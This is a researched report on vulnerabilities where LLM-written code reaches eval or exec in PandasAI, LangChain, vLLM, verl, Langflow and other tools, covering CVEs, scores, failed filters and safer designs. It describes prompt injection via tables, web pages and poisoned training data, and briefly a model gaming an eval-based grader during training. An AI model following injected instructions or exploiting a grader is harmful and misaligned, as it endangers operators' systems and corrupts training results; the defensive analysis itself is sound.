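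The demonstration for CVE-2026-4998 is weaker than NVIDIA's in one respect. YLChen-007 ran it against a small server written to reproduce the vulnerable code path, rather than a finished product with a commercial model. It confirms what happens once hostile code reaches `exec`, but not how often a current model would write such code. A well-trained model may refuse an obviously hostile request, though developers shouldn't rely on that.

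No fix seems to have followed in the next few months. depscope's *pandasai* still listed 3.0.0 as the newest version in May 2026, with about 34,000 downloads a week. In August, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) listed no vendor fix or workaround, even though its recommended action was "Immediate Patch". A team with a later release can check whether it fixes the problem from the default value of `sandbox` in the `Agent` class.

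A team that relied on package scanners could have missed this, because depscope listed no known vulnerabilities for 3.0.0 and in June Safety listed it as the "latest secure version". The official description gives the affected versions as "up to 3.0.0", but the submission gives 3.0.0 and later. The submission's range fits the explanation better, because the earlier versions still had the checks.

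### Why the scores differ

CVE-2024-12366 has a critical CVSS score of 9.8, and CVE-2026-4998 scores 7.3 under the same version of CVSS. The ratings behind these scores, which come from Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53529 · Pypi · Pandasai* (2026) and Tenable's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026), don't support the conclusion that PandasAI had become safer.

| Rating | CVE-2024-12366 | CVE-2026-4998 |
|---|---|---|
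| Attacker can reach it over a network | Yes | Yes |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges needed | None | None |
| Action by a victim needed | None | None |
| Damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability | High | Low |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 9.8 | 7.3 |

The scores differ only because of the expected damage. If the assessors had rated the 2026 damage as high, the formula would again give 9.8. It's hard to see why they didn't, since in both cases the attacker's code runs with the same permissions as the application, and the 2026 version has fewer obstacles. YLChen-007 rated the same flaw with values that produce a 10.

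The damage also depends on the installation, which neither score takes into account. "Low" would be badly wrong for a server that holds database passwords, and "high" might overstate the risk for a throwaway notebook with no valuable data.

The change history in vuln.today's *Pandasai CVE-2026-4998* (2026) shows that the flaw's CVSS version 4 score dropped from 6.9 to 5.5 on 29 April 2026. The score fell because the assessors recorded that a proof of concept existed, not because the flaw had been repaired. Version 4 scores a flaw as if real attacks are taking place unless someone specifies otherwise, so recording only a proof of concept lowers the number. Tenable also estimates the chance of exploitation at less than 0.1%. These figures help in deciding which of a hundred alerts to handle first, and they suggest that attackers weren't targeting PandasAI in large numbers, but they give little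 indication of what an attack would do to a particular company.

### LlamaIndex and its "safe" evaluator

LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting language models to data, went through a similar sequence. Its `PandasQueryEngine` also answers questions about a table by having a model write Python. OSV's *GHSA-2xxc-73fv-36f7* (2023) records a flaw in versions up to 0.7.13 that let an outsider run code through this feature, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

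Later versions passed the generated code through functions named `safe_exec` and `safe_eval`, which checked for forbidden operations and allowed imports from only nine libraries. *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, points out that six of the nine were large third-party packages. One was pandas, which can read and write files and load saved Python objects from the internet. Loading such an object can run code hidden inside it.

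HiddenLayer's researchers used a permitted pandas function that was dangerous on its own, whereas NVIDIA had gone through permitted libraries to reach forbidden ones. Pandas would be difficult to remove from the list of permitted libraries, since the feature exists to answer questions about pandas tables. The maintainers could block individual functions, but they would have to find every risky one in a very large package and check again after each update.

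The researchers hid their instructions in the table, as in CVE-2024-23752. They scored the flaw 7.8, partly because a victim has to load the table and ask a question about it.

The published code has an odd exception for versions of Python older than 3.9. On those versions, the feature logged a warning and returned the model's code as text instead of running it. Users with older versions were therefore safer, but the same question could give them a few lines of Python where other users got an answer.

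LlamaIndex has another feature, Evaporate, that extracts facts from documents. A user might want the price from each of a thousand product pages. The model reads some sample text and writes a Python function to find the price, and LlamaIndex runs that function on the documents. This is probably much cheaper than asking a model about every page. The user gets a table of prices without typing anything that looks like code or requesting a calculation.

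HiddenLayer's *Exec on untrusted LLM output leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024) explains that Evaporate passed the model-written function to `exec` without any checks. Text hidden in a web page could influence what the model wrote. The only limit was a one-second timer, which can stop an endless loop but not a harmful command that finishes quickly. HiddenLayer scored the flaw 8.8.

The developers acknowledged this in a source code comment: "There are definitely security holes with this approach, use with caution." When HiddenLayer contacted LlamaIndex on 6 June 2024, the company replied the same day that its security policy exempted both features from CVEs. `PandasQueryEngine` was in a package marked as experimental, and Evaporate was known to use `exec`.

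That is a reasonable position towards a programmer who reads the source or the security policy. But a comment beside the call to `exec` doesn't help someone using an application that a programmer built with PandasAI. Refusing a CVE also makes it harder for automated scanners, which depend on these identifiers, to warn teams about code they haven't inspected.

### Does only isolation work?

NVIDIA concludes that containment is "the only scalable solution" and that sanitization should be an additional layer. A filter's author has to anticipate dangerous behavior even in libraries that other people wrote. If hostile code gets past the filter, a sandbox can still keep it away from the application's passwords and other users' data.

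NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its article recommends NVIDIA's toolkit for running code in sandboxes. But HiddenLayer found the same weakness in another company's filter, and PandasAI's maintainers failed to fix it in theirs with import lists, restricted functions, keyword searches and a second model. The case against relying on filters is very strong for full Python with large data libraries. It is weaker for small languages, since a filter that permits only numbers and the four arithmetic signs has far fewer cases to cover.

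Filters still have some value. NVIDIA credits them with reducing opportunistic attacks, and they can also catch a model's accidental mistakes. Isolation also has limits. A sandboxed program still has access to the table it was given, so an attacker could make it return a false total. Developers can also leave part of the work outside the container, as they did with PandasAI's SQL function.

The main argument for keeping isolation optional is convenience. PandasAI is popular with analysts who want to install one package and ask a question. Many of them don't have Docker, and some can't install it on a company laptop. A hosted service avoids this problem because the provider runs the computers. Snowflake, for example, runs generated code in an isolated environment by default, according to its *Cortex Agent code execution tool*.

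Vanna's maintainer similarly argued that a person working alone gains little from protection against their own questions. This argument is less convincing for PandasAI, because an analyst may still download a table from a stranger, and the table's contents can reach the model. The analyst's laptop may also hold more valuable files than a carefully configured server.

Convenience also doesn't explain why version 3 removed the old checks for people who weren't using the sandbox. The checks interfered with harmless questions and, as NVIDIA warned about filters in general, could create a false sense of security. But those problems justify removing the checks only if something better has replaced them. The maintainers could have made `Agent` refuse to run generated code until the developer either supplied a sandbox or explicitly chose to go without one. An analyst without Docker would then have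 had to type one extra argument.

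## LangChain's math chains and three successive formula evaluators

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. It includes ready-made sequences of steps, called chains, and one of them, `LLMMathChain`, answers arithmetic questions. LangChain's developers used three different formula evaluators in their math chains, and all three could run Python unrelated to math. Arithmetic should be easier to secure than PandasAI's handling of tables, because a calculator needs only numbers, operators and a few functions.

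### Why LangChain gave the model a calculator

*LLM Math*, an early page in LangChain's documentation, includes a sample prompt that begins "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math." OpenAI introduced the GPT-3 model in 2020. According to the prompt, the model can do basic sums but tends to make up precise, wrong answers to harder ones, and it can now run Python.

The page gives a harmless example question, "What is 13 raised to the .3432 power?" The chain sends the model this question in a prompt requesting Python code. The model replies with two lines, `import math` and `print(math.pow(13, .3432))`. The chain extracts and runs those lines, then returns the printed result, 2.4116004626599237. The example turns on the `verbose` option, which shows the code to the developer. An application would normally show its users only the number.

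Developers had fair notice that LangChain's *LLMMathChain* ran code, because its class description includes the phrase "executes python code to do math". As with PandasAI, the execution was hidden mainly from people using a finished application.

Developers could also give the calculator to an agent. LangChain's notebook *Agent Benchmarking* sets up an agent with a web search tool and the math chain. In such a setup, the agent's model writes the calculator's question, possibly just after reading a web page, so indirect prompt injection could in principle reach the calculation too.

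### Running the model's code with exec

The first version of the chain passed the generated code to `exec`. NVIDIA's red team, which later tested PandasAI, explains in *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* that the developers expected the prompt to limit the model to code for solving math problems. But prompt injection could make it write other code, and the evaluator had full access to Python. The team confirmed this with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, in a demonstration that only displayed a file's contents.

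Several people found the problem independently. A third party reported it in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February. At the end of March, NVIDIA requested a CVE because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not yet dealt with it. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) dates the entry to 5 April and gives a score of 9.8. The flaw was therefore public on GitHub for about two months before scanners that relied on CVEs could detect it.

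An early patch would have left most of the danger in place. Include Security, a consultancy that reviewed LangChain code for the American consumer organization Consumer Reports, describes the patch in *Who's Verifying the Verifier*. The patch's author had noticed that `eval` stopped some of the attacks in the original report. The reviewers called the fix "almost as bad as the initial problem" because `eval` can still run system commands, as other contributors pointed out at the time.

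The maintainers then replaced Python with numexpr, a library for numerical formulas. In a note on the change, which appears with a copy of LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, the developer argued that "for a calculator tool, only mathematical expressions should be permitted". For the example question, the model now needed to write only `13 ** .3432`. The developer tested the new version on LangChain's math dataset and got the same score as before. The developer acknowledged that the dataset was limited, but the result suggests that the calculator never needed most of what `exec` allowed.

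The sources disagree about which release contained the change. NVIDIA gives 0.0.141 and Safety gives 0.0.142. GitLab lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected and still listed no solution in May 2026. The range probably ends at 0.0.131 because that was the newest version when someone filed the CVE. If so, the next nine or ten releases were still vulnerable but outside the official range, and a scanner would not have flagged them.

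### numexpr's own call to eval

numexpr speeds up calculations on large arrays of numbers. A scientist writes a formula such as `3*a+4*b` as text, and the library computes it for every pair of values, using less memory than ordinary Python. It looks like a good choice for a calculator, because its formulas contain only math. But numexpr passed the text of the formula to Python's `eval` in order to read it.

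That was reasonable for the library's original users, who mostly wrote their own formulas and ran them on their own machines. But LangChain's developers were giving it formulas that a model had written in response to strangers' questions. They had removed `exec` from the chain, but a similar call remained in a dependency, where someone reviewing only LangChain's source would not have seen it.

Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* dates the flaw's discovery to July 2023. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023) dates its publication to 1 September and covers every LangChain version before 0.0.308. CVE-2023-39631 has the same component severity ratings as the first flaw, so it also scores 9.8.

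numexpr's maintainers responded in version 2.8.5. Their announcement to other developers, from NumExpr, explains that "numerous projects seem to be using NumExpr for parsing user inputs". They added a `validate` function, which checks a formula without computing it, and a filter that examines the text before `eval` receives it. NumExpr's *Release Notes* list what the filter rejects: double underscores, colons, semicolons, and any use of a dot to reach part of an object, except `.r` and `.i` for the real and imaginary parts of a number. The security company Miggo adds the opening square bracket to the list. Python uses double underscores for many of its internal names and semicolons to separate statements, while a formula like `13 ** .3432` needs neither.

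Even this short list blocked legitimate work. McLeod (2023) told users in *ANN* on 12 September that the filter was rejecting numbers in scientific notation and variable names that pandas uses internally. Version 2.8.6 loosened the rules, and 2.8.7 loosened them again by allowing double underscores in the middle of a name. PandasAI's keyword filter had a similar problem with the word "osmosis", though numexpr's maintainers had a much smaller language to filter.

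Version 2.8.6 also let developers turn off the filter with an environment variable, which applies to the whole program. A team that used it to get pandas working again would, by default, also have removed the filter from any math chain in the same program.

LangChain's part of the fix came in version 0.0.308. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) describes this fix only by noting that numexpr is an optional dependency, so installing LangChain doesn't automatically install it. Fewer machines therefore have the library, but applications that use `LLMMathChain` still need it, and for them the numexpr version matters at least as much as the LangChain version. Miggo lists two patched packages, LangChain 0.0.308 and numexpr 2.8.5. A team that updated only LangChain might still have had an unfiltered `eval`.

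### Parsing a formula and evaluating it as Python

A program can compute a formula without giving it to Python at all. The developer first writes down a grammar, which is a fixed set of rules for what counts as a formula. A grammar for basic sums needs only three rules:

- An expression is a term, or several terms joined by `+` or `-`.
- A term is a factor, or several factors joined by `*` or `/`.
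- A factor is a number, or an expression in parentheses.

The parser reads `(2 + 3) * 4` as a term made of two factors, one of which is an expression in parentheses. The program adds 2 and 3, multiplies the result by 4, using its own routines for both operations, and returns 20. If the text contains a word, the parser finds no rule that allows it and stops with an error, so the developer doesn't have to predict which words would be harmful.

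Python's `eval` also parses its input, so the two approaches are easy to confuse. According to Real Python's *Python's eval()*, `eval` parses the expression, compiles it to bytecode (instructions for the Python interpreter), evaluates it and returns the result. It uses Python's own grammar, which includes function calls. One harmless example in the tutorial is `sum([8, 16, 32])`, which returns 56. The three rules above would reject this at the letter "s", but `eval` finds the function `sum` and calls it, as it would any other function it could find.

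numexpr's filter falls between these approaches. It rejects some characters and gives everything else to `eval`, so its safety depends on the maintainers having identified every character that matters. A fixed grammar rejects everything except what the developer has listed.

A fixed grammar supports only the operations it defines. The three rules can't handle 13 to the power of .3432, so the developer would have to add powers, then perhaps square roots and logarithms, each with its own routine. Powers and factorials also let someone request a calculation too large to finish, so even a strict calculator needs limits on size and time.

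A dedicated parser can also have flaws. expr-eval is a JavaScript library for evaluating formulas safely. In November 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-12735* (2025) recorded that an attacker could run arbitrary code by supplying a specially made set of variables with the formula, because the library did not validate them properly. CERT/CC describes a second flaw in the same library, involving how JavaScript objects inherit properties from one another. A developer who chooses a parser must therefore check what its evaluator can reach, including through variables.

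### The experimental package

On 21 July 2023, while the second flaw was coming to light, LangChain's founder, Harrison Chase, began moving components with known CVEs out of the main library. *remove CVEs* (Chase, 2023) lists three: a chain that solves problems by having the model write Python, a chain that queries databases, and a function that loads saved prompts. Chase noted "Zero changes to functionality", so anyone who used the code from its new location got the same vulnerabilities.

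Ten days later the maintainers published their reasons. LangChain (2023) said the project had started out "highly experimental", with many features that connected models to other systems, where unsafe output could do damage. A separate package, `langchain_experimental`, would let the maintainers keep adding riskier features quickly while making the main library dependable enough for production.

There is a good case for moving the risky chains to a separate package. Developers who have to install something called "experimental" get a warning that a comment in the source code can't give, and people who never use the chains no longer have them installed. In LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, the maintainers openly acknowledged that sandboxing Python is very hard, that their own mitigations were no substitute for it, and that a proper sandbox has to run outside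 the process that uses the package, so they left sandboxing to the user.

When Include Security examined a related LangChain component that answers questions about tables, vulnerability databases recommended upgrading to a version that supposedly fixed the flaw. The reviewers found that LangChain's developers had described the code as deprecated but had only moved it to the experimental directory, where it was still exploitable. An automated assistant had closed several discussions about real sandboxing as inactive. Consumer Reports, which had wanted to answer questions such as which lightweight snowblower rated highest, reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began trying other approaches.

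The maintainers wrote that they had moved "all components that raised CVEs". `LLMMathChain` had received one in April, but it wasn't on Chase's list and stayed in the main library. The maintainers presumably considered it fixed, since it now used numexpr. Its second CVE appeared a month after their post.

### SymPy and the third CVE

On 5 October 2023, LangChain's developers added `LLMSymbolicMathChain` to the experimental package. numexpr returns numbers, but some questions require algebra, such as simplifying a formula that contains an unknown x. The new chain used SymPy, a Python library that works with symbols. SymPy's tutorial *Basic Operations* shows how the `sympify` function converts text into a formula. Given `x**2 + 3*x - 1/2`, it returns an expression that evaluates to 19/2 when the user sets x to 2.

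Directly below that example, the tutorial has a warning: "sympify uses eval. Don't use it on unsanitized input." The new chain passed the model's text to sympify.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2023 | First public report that `LLMMathChain` runs generated code with `exec` |
| 5 April 2023 | CVE-2023-29374 published |
| 1 September 2023 | CVE-2023-39631 published, for numexpr's use of `eval` |
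| 5 October 2023 | `LLMSymbolicMathChain` introduced, using `sympify` |
| 19 September 2024 | CVE-2024-46946 published, for `sympify`'s use of `eval` |

The new chain arrived 34 days after a CVE was published for the same kind of mistake in the project's other math chain. The third CVE appeared almost a year later. The experimental package may have contributed to the repeated mistake, since the maintainers had said they hoped the separation would let them accept such features faster. Whoever wrote the chain may also have been unaware of the numexpr problem. The developers could at least say that numexpr's call to `eval` was hard to see from outside, but SymPy's documentation disclosed its call beside the example a newcomer would be most likely to copy.

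OSV's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) also gives this flaw a score of 9.8, and lists versions 0.1.17 through 0.3.0 of the experimental package as affected. That range seems to be wrong, apparently because someone mixed up two numbering systems. Version 0.1.17 belongs to LangChain's main package. The affected releases OSV lists for the experimental package include 0.0.58 to 0.0.65, but none numbered 0.1 or 0.2. A scanner that only compares numbers would treat version 0.0.65 as older than the first vulnerable one and give no alert.

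The maintainers later changed the chain so that it does not start unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_requests` to `True` or `False`. With `True`, the chain still uses `sympify`, though the accompanying text strongly discourages this in production. With `False`, it uses another SymPy function, `parse_expr`, with a list of about thirty permitted functions and constants, including sine, square root and pi.

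Requiring an explicit choice is better than a hidden default, but the recommended option is less strict than it appears. Despite its name, `parse_expr` uses `eval` rather than checking text against a small fixed grammar. SymPy's *Parsing* warns, as the documentation for `sympify` does, that the function shouldn't receive unsanitized input. LangChain's code passes it the model's formula unfiltered, so the protection depends on the list of names, and restricting names doesn't make `eval` secure.

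Other developers have made the same mistake with this function. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Qwed package* (2026) describes a server that passed users' input to `parse_expr` with no restriction on names, so anyone with a free account could run Python on it. Some programs that grade a model's math answers also use SymPy to read them. *safersympify*, a small package written as an alternative, accepts only listed operators and functions, but according to its description, it doesn't prevent every attack.

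According to its source code, the symbolic chain first looks for a formula in a marked block of the model's reply and evaluates it if found. If there is no such block but the reply contains "Answer:", the chain returns the model's own answer without calculating anything. The output begins with "Answer:" in both cases, so the user can't tell whether SymPy computed the result or the model predicted it.

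### The chains in 2026

The maintainers have stopped supporting the experimental package. LangChain's page for it says the package is "being sunset", and Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, lists the repository as archived and last changed on 22 May 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026), a new advisory for the SymPy flaw, was published on 29 June, five weeks after that change. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) lists no solution. A team that still uses the chain can check whether its copy requires the `allow_dangerous_requests` setting, but it can't expect further fixes from the original project.

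`LLMMathChain` is still available, now in `langchain_classic`, a package for LangChain's older components. LangChain (2026) released version 1.0.7 of that package on 7 May with the label "Production/Stable". The maintainers deprecated the chain in version 0.2.13 and plan to remove it in 2.0.0. They advise developers to build an agent with a calculator tool instead.

The reference page for LangChain's old chain includes sample code for a replacement and a trace of a harmless example. The user asks, "What is 551368 divided by 82". The model calls a tool named `calculator` with the expression `551368 / 82`, the tool returns 6724.0, and the model gives the answer in a sentence. As in Vanna 2.0, a named tool that a reviewer can find in a list now does the calculation.

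The sample code inside that tool calls numexpr's `evaluate`, giving the formula no access to global names and supplying only pi and e. But numexpr's release notes up to version 2.13 list no replacement for the underlying `eval`, so a developer who follows the example still depends on the character filter. They should check that the installed numexpr is version 2.8.5 or later and that the filter is on.

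## Parsers, graders and validators that evaluate a model's answer

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found calls to `eval` or `exec` in parsers, graders and validators of model replies, although such software doesn't seem to need to run code. vLLM used `eval` to turn text into typed values, verl used it to test whether two answers were equal, and Langflow checked generated code by running it.

### How vLLM reads a request for a tool

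vLLM is an open-source program for serving language models. A company installs it on its own computers, loads a model, and lets its applications send prompts and receive replies.

Some of those applications offer the model tools. For example, a hotel's booking assistant might have a tool that searches for free rooms. The application sends vLLM the guest's question and a description of the tool, which gives each parameter's name and type, such as a whole number for the number of nights and a list for the room types. To start a search, the model writes a text request that names the tool and the values to use. vLLM finds the request in the reply, converts it into a structured record and returns the record to the application, which decides whether to run the search. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing*, the documentation for a similar serving system, describes tool calling as "returning function arguments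 for your application to execute", which means the server itself doesn't run the tools.

Model families write these requests in different formats, so vLLM has several parsers. The one for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, receives every value as text and has to work out whether `3` means the number three or just the character. To do so, it looks up the parameter's type in the tool description. The source code in vLLM's documentation for version 0.10.0 shows what happened next:

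| Type in the tool description | What the parser did with the text |
|---|---|
| Text | Kept it as it was |
| Whole or decimal number | Converted it, or kept the text if that failed |
| True or false | Checked whether it was the word "true" |
| Object (a set of named values) | Read it as JSON, a standard format for structured data, and passed it to `eval` if that failed |
| Any other type, including a list | Passed it to `eval` |

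The fallback to `eval` accepted answers that a model had written in Python syntax instead of JSON. JSON requires double quotation marks and a lowercase `true`, while Python also accepts single quotation marks and writes `True`. Models trained on a lot of Python sometimes mix the two, and might give the room types as `['single', 'double']`. A JSON parser rejects that text, but `eval` turns it into a list. However, `eval` would also run any other Python expression in the answer on the server.

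The parser's log gave operators little warning, because it mentioned `eval` only when the call failed. In that case, the parser also kept the original text.

### The three conditions for reaching eval

vLLM (2025) published its own advisory on 20 August 2025, under the identifier CVE-2025-9141. An attacker could reach the call to `eval` only if three things were true:

- The operator had enabled tool calling, with the option `--enable-auto-tool-choice`.
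- The operator had chosen the Qwen3-Coder parser, with `--tool-call-parser qwen3_coder`.
- The tool description did not explicitly define the parameter's type, or gave a type that the parser did not recognize.

The last condition wasn't rare. The parser had no rule for lists, which are one of the basic JSON types, so a hotel that correctly described its room types as a list would have met the condition. A parameter with no type may have been safer, judging by a copy of the parser on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which treats such a parameter as text.

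An operator who enabled tool calling knew that the model would request actions, so vLLM was not a non-agentic feature like a chart button. But the operator could reasonably believe that any action would take place in the application, where developers could restrict or remove the tools. A review of the hotel's tools would have covered the room search, but probably not the step that turned two room types into a list.

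The conversion also took place before the application received the record. Many applications ask a person to approve each tool call, but `eval` would already have run by the time the approval button appeared, so an application that discarded the request would have been just as exposed.

vLLM can also stream a reply, which means sending it in pieces as the model writes it. In that mode, the parser forwarded each value as plain text. It then ran the conversion anyway when the request was complete, to update its own record of the call.

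### A warning before the merge

vLLM's maintainers added the parser in July 2025, and it first appeared in version 0.10.0. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, an automated reviewer, Google's Gemini code assistant, had identified the call to `eval` as a critical vulnerability, but someone merged the code without dealing with the comment. Wiz labels its page as AI-generated, so the account deserves some caution, though it does refer to the public merge request. If it's right, better detection would not have helped. An ordinary code scanner had similarly picked out PandasAI's `exec` call a year before its CVE.

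The repair was quick once the report reached people who acted on it. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141 vllm* (2025) shows that the Linux company opened an entry on 19 August with a deadline of the following day. vLLM removed the call in version 0.10.1.1, released on 20 August. Only versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 had contained it.

The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8, which is high but not critical. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that the rating stayed below critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. Without that requirement, the formula would give 9.8.

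The login requirement may protect less than it appears to. In the hotel example, the booking application logs in to vLLM with its own account. A guest has no account there, but the guest's words reach the model through the application, and so might a review or an email that the assistant reads.

vLLM filed the flaw under deserialization, the general term for turning stored or transmitted text back into data, and Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, cite it as an example of software consuming a model's output unsafely. A team that searched vulnerability lists only for code injection could have missed it.

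Upgrading vLLM doesn't change files copied from it. The Hugging Face copy, posted with a model's weights in August 2025, has the same fallback to `eval`, but the advisory covers only the vLLM package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) listed the flaw again under a new number in July 2026, with the same two affected versions. An operator who loads a parser from elsewhere has to check that file separately.

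### Converting values without running them

A converter can read lists and objects without being able to call functions. Python's `ast.literal_eval` does this by accepting only written-out values such as numbers, text, lists and `True`. It turns `['single', 'double']` into a list but rejects an expression that calls a function. vllm-mlx, a separate serving program, uses it with a JSON reader in its parser for Qwen3 models.

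The converter also needs to fail harmlessly. vLLM's parser already did this for numbers by keeping the original text when a conversion failed. The application might then receive text where it expected a list, and have to reject the request or ask the model to try again. That is a minor drawback, because an application should check the values it receives anyway.

A parser that recognizes more types sends fewer values to any fallback. A newer vLLM parser for another model family has a fixed table of alternative type names, so it treats "list" as an array and "varchar" as text. Very large or deeply nested values can exhaust a server's memory even with `literal_eval`, so a limit on length is sensible too.

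### verl and the comparison of two matrices

verl is an open-source framework from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for training language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a grader scores its answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This happens a great many times, so the grader is usually a program rather than a person.

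A math answer of one half can appear as `1/2`, `0.5` or a fraction in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and a grader that only compared characters would mark two of these forms wrong. verl's `math_equal` function therefore has separate rules for different kinds of answer.

One of those rules contained `eval`. According to VulDB's *Submit #795257* (2026), the function used it when the correct answer was a LaTeX matrix and the model's answer began and ended with square brackets, as in the harmless `[[1, 0], [0, 1]]`. To compare the two, the grader turned the model's answer into rows of numbers by running it as Python, with no filter or sandbox.

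ZAST.AI, the security company that found the flaw, submitted its report on 2 April 2026. The advisory for CVE-2026-6878, OSV's *GHSA-h57c-v2v3-5v3v* (2026), followed on 23 April. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) notes that verl's makers did not respond when told of the problem.

The databases differ on whether a fix exists. GitLab lists versions up to 0.7.1 as affected, and its entry links to the source code of 0.7.1. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) lists only versions before 0.7.1 as affected and recommends upgrading to 0.7.1. A team that follows Mend.io's advice should check whether the upgrade removed the call from `math_equal` in its own copy.

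The scores differ widely too. OSV gives 5.6 under CVSS version 3 and 2.9 under version 4, while ZAST.AI's own report, *verl math_equal() Arbitrary Code Execution via Unsafe eval()*, gives 8.1 under version 3. Under version 3, OSV and ZAST.AI both rate the attack as difficult and differ only on the expected damage, which OSV rates as low and ZAST.AI as high. PandasAI's two scores differed for the same reason. ZAST.AI's rating seems more accurate for a real training run. ZeroPath, another security company, points out that an attack could affect the integrity of the model, the training machines and whatever the team later builds with the model.

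### Why researchers treat grading as passive

A grader returns a score, and `math_equal` is named like a comparison, so nobody would expect either to have side effects. The function also runs deep inside a training program, with no public text box and no user who might be hostile.

Developers tend to trust a model's reply as "system-generated output", as the newsletter Security Unlocked puts it. This is especially easy in training, because the researchers chose the problems and the model is their own. But they may have downloaded the problems from a public collection. In ZAST.AI's scenario, an attacker plants instructions in the training data, and the model follows them when it answers a matrix problem.

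That attack has several uncertain steps, and a closed research cluster with carefully chosen data faces much less risk than a public server. None of the advisories reports a real victim. Even without an attacker, researchers using reinforcement learning have another reason to keep `eval` out of a grader. If a model happened to write an answer whose execution raised its own score, training would make similar answers more likely, because it reinforces whatever scores well.

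A more ordinary problem is that `eval` can finish calculations the model was supposed to do. If the correct entry were 4 and the model wrote `2 + 2`, `eval` would return 4, and the grader could mark an unfinished sum as correct. Researchers testing whether the model can add would get a misleading result.

A grader that doesn't execute code reads the model's answer and the reference answer into the same fixed structure and compares them piece by piece. For matrices, it can read the rows as JSON, check that the two matrices have the same shape, and compare each pair of numbers, allowing for small rounding differences. An answer that contains anything else counts as unreadable.

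This would sometimes mark a correct answer wrong, for example when a matrix entry is the square root of 2 and the grader has no rule for roots. In training, these errors discourage the model from giving correct answers. The developer can add the missing rules to a small grammar, or instruct the model to give matrices in a single format. Sending the difficult entries to SymPy's usual parsing functions would reintroduce `eval`, because those functions use it.

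### Langflow and the check that ran the code

Langflow is a tool for building AI agents and workflows out of connected components. Its Agentic Assistant helps users write new components. If a user asks for one that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, for example, the model writes the Python code and Langflow checks it before returning it.

Corgea's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation*, which reproduces Langflow's own advisory, says the assistant's validation phase "appears intended to validate generated component code", but the implementation ran the code and then created a working object from it on the server. Safety's *PyPI* (2026) traces the route through `extract_component_code` and `validate_component_code` to `create_class`, which calls `exec`.

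A developer could easily make this mistake, because loading a Python class looks like a passive step. Python executes a class definition as soon as it reaches it, whereas in many languages a definition only describes what the program could do later. When `exec` runs a file containing one class, it immediately runs the import lines, any statements outside the class, and the statements in the class body. Creating an object then runs the class's setup code. The temperature component might never convert a temperature during the check, but Python would still have run much of the code the model wrote.

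A user who receives code can normally read it before deciding to run it, and Langflow's validation step removed that opportunity. The user had asked for code and probably meant to run it, so a developer trying Langflow on a private laptop may have lost little. On a shared server, however, the operator may let someone use the assistant without intending to let them run Python. The feature's name includes the word "agentic", but that doesn't tell users that the checking stage runs the code.

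The flaw, CVE-2026-33873, has critical scores of 9.3 under CVSS version 4 and 9.9 under version 3, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33873* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-33873* lists version 1.9.0 as the fix. According to *CVE-2026-33873* by the security company SentinelOne, the patch changes the validation logic so that it no longer runs generated code. Teams that can't upgrade can disable the assistant or restrict it to trusted users.

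A validator can check many properties of Python code without running it. Python can parse the code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its statements. The validator can then use the tree to confirm that the code has no syntax errors, defines one component of the expected kind, and declares the right inputs and outputs.

A syntax check can't confirm that the component works. Checking that it converts 212 degrees Fahrenheit to 100 degrees Celsius requires running the code. Langflow's developers could offer that as a separate test in a sandbox, with a button labeled to describe what it does. Code that passes a syntax check may still be unsafe to run, as PandasAI's experience with filters showed.

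### PPTAgent and the slide commands

To its users, PPTAgent is a tool that makes PowerPoint slides on request, though OSV's *CVE-2026-42079* (2026) calls it "an agentic framework for reflective PowerPoint generation".

To edit a presentation in PPTAgent, the model writes a series of actions, such as `replace_title(2, "Spring sales")` (an invented example). According to OSV's *GHSA-89g2-xw5c-v95p* (2026), PPTAgent's `execute_actions` function ran these actions with `eval`. Python's built-in functions were also available, so the model's text could do more than edit slides.

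The mechanism is closest to vLLM's, because the program only needed to read a name and a few values from text. Unlike vLLM, PPTAgent then had to act on them. A version that didn't execute the model's output as code would look up `replace_title` in a fixed list of editing functions, read `2` and "Spring sales" as plain values, and call the function itself. If the name wasn't on the list, the program would stop. The model could also return the same information as JSON, so the program wouldn't have to interpret anything that looks like Python.

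The case for `eval` is weaker here than for generated charts, because the developers of a slide editor with a fixed set of actions would lose little by allowing only those actions.

The flaw is rated 8.6 as a local attack that requires some action by the user, which would fit someone making slides from a stranger's document. PPTAgent's developers have fixed it, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-42079* (2026) identifies the fix by the code change, 418491a, rather than by a release number, so users have to check whether their copy includes that change.

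### Langroid's openly agentic calculations

Langroid is a Python framework for building language model applications, and its makers openly describe it in terms of agents. Its `TableChatAgent` component answers questions about tables with a tool called `pandas_eval`. A developer can see from those two names that the model may call a tool that evaluates something. A review for excessive agency would have a good chance of finding this tool, unlike vLLM's converter or verl's grader.

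Code execution is less obvious in another Langroid component, `LanceDocChatAgent`, which answers questions about a collection of documents, such as the average price across a set of property listings. The model writes a query plan, and one field holds a calculation to perform on the matching records. The person asking about prices would see only the resulting number. OSV's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) explains that Langroid ran this calculation through the `eval` function in pandas, so an attacker could make the agent run harmful commands.

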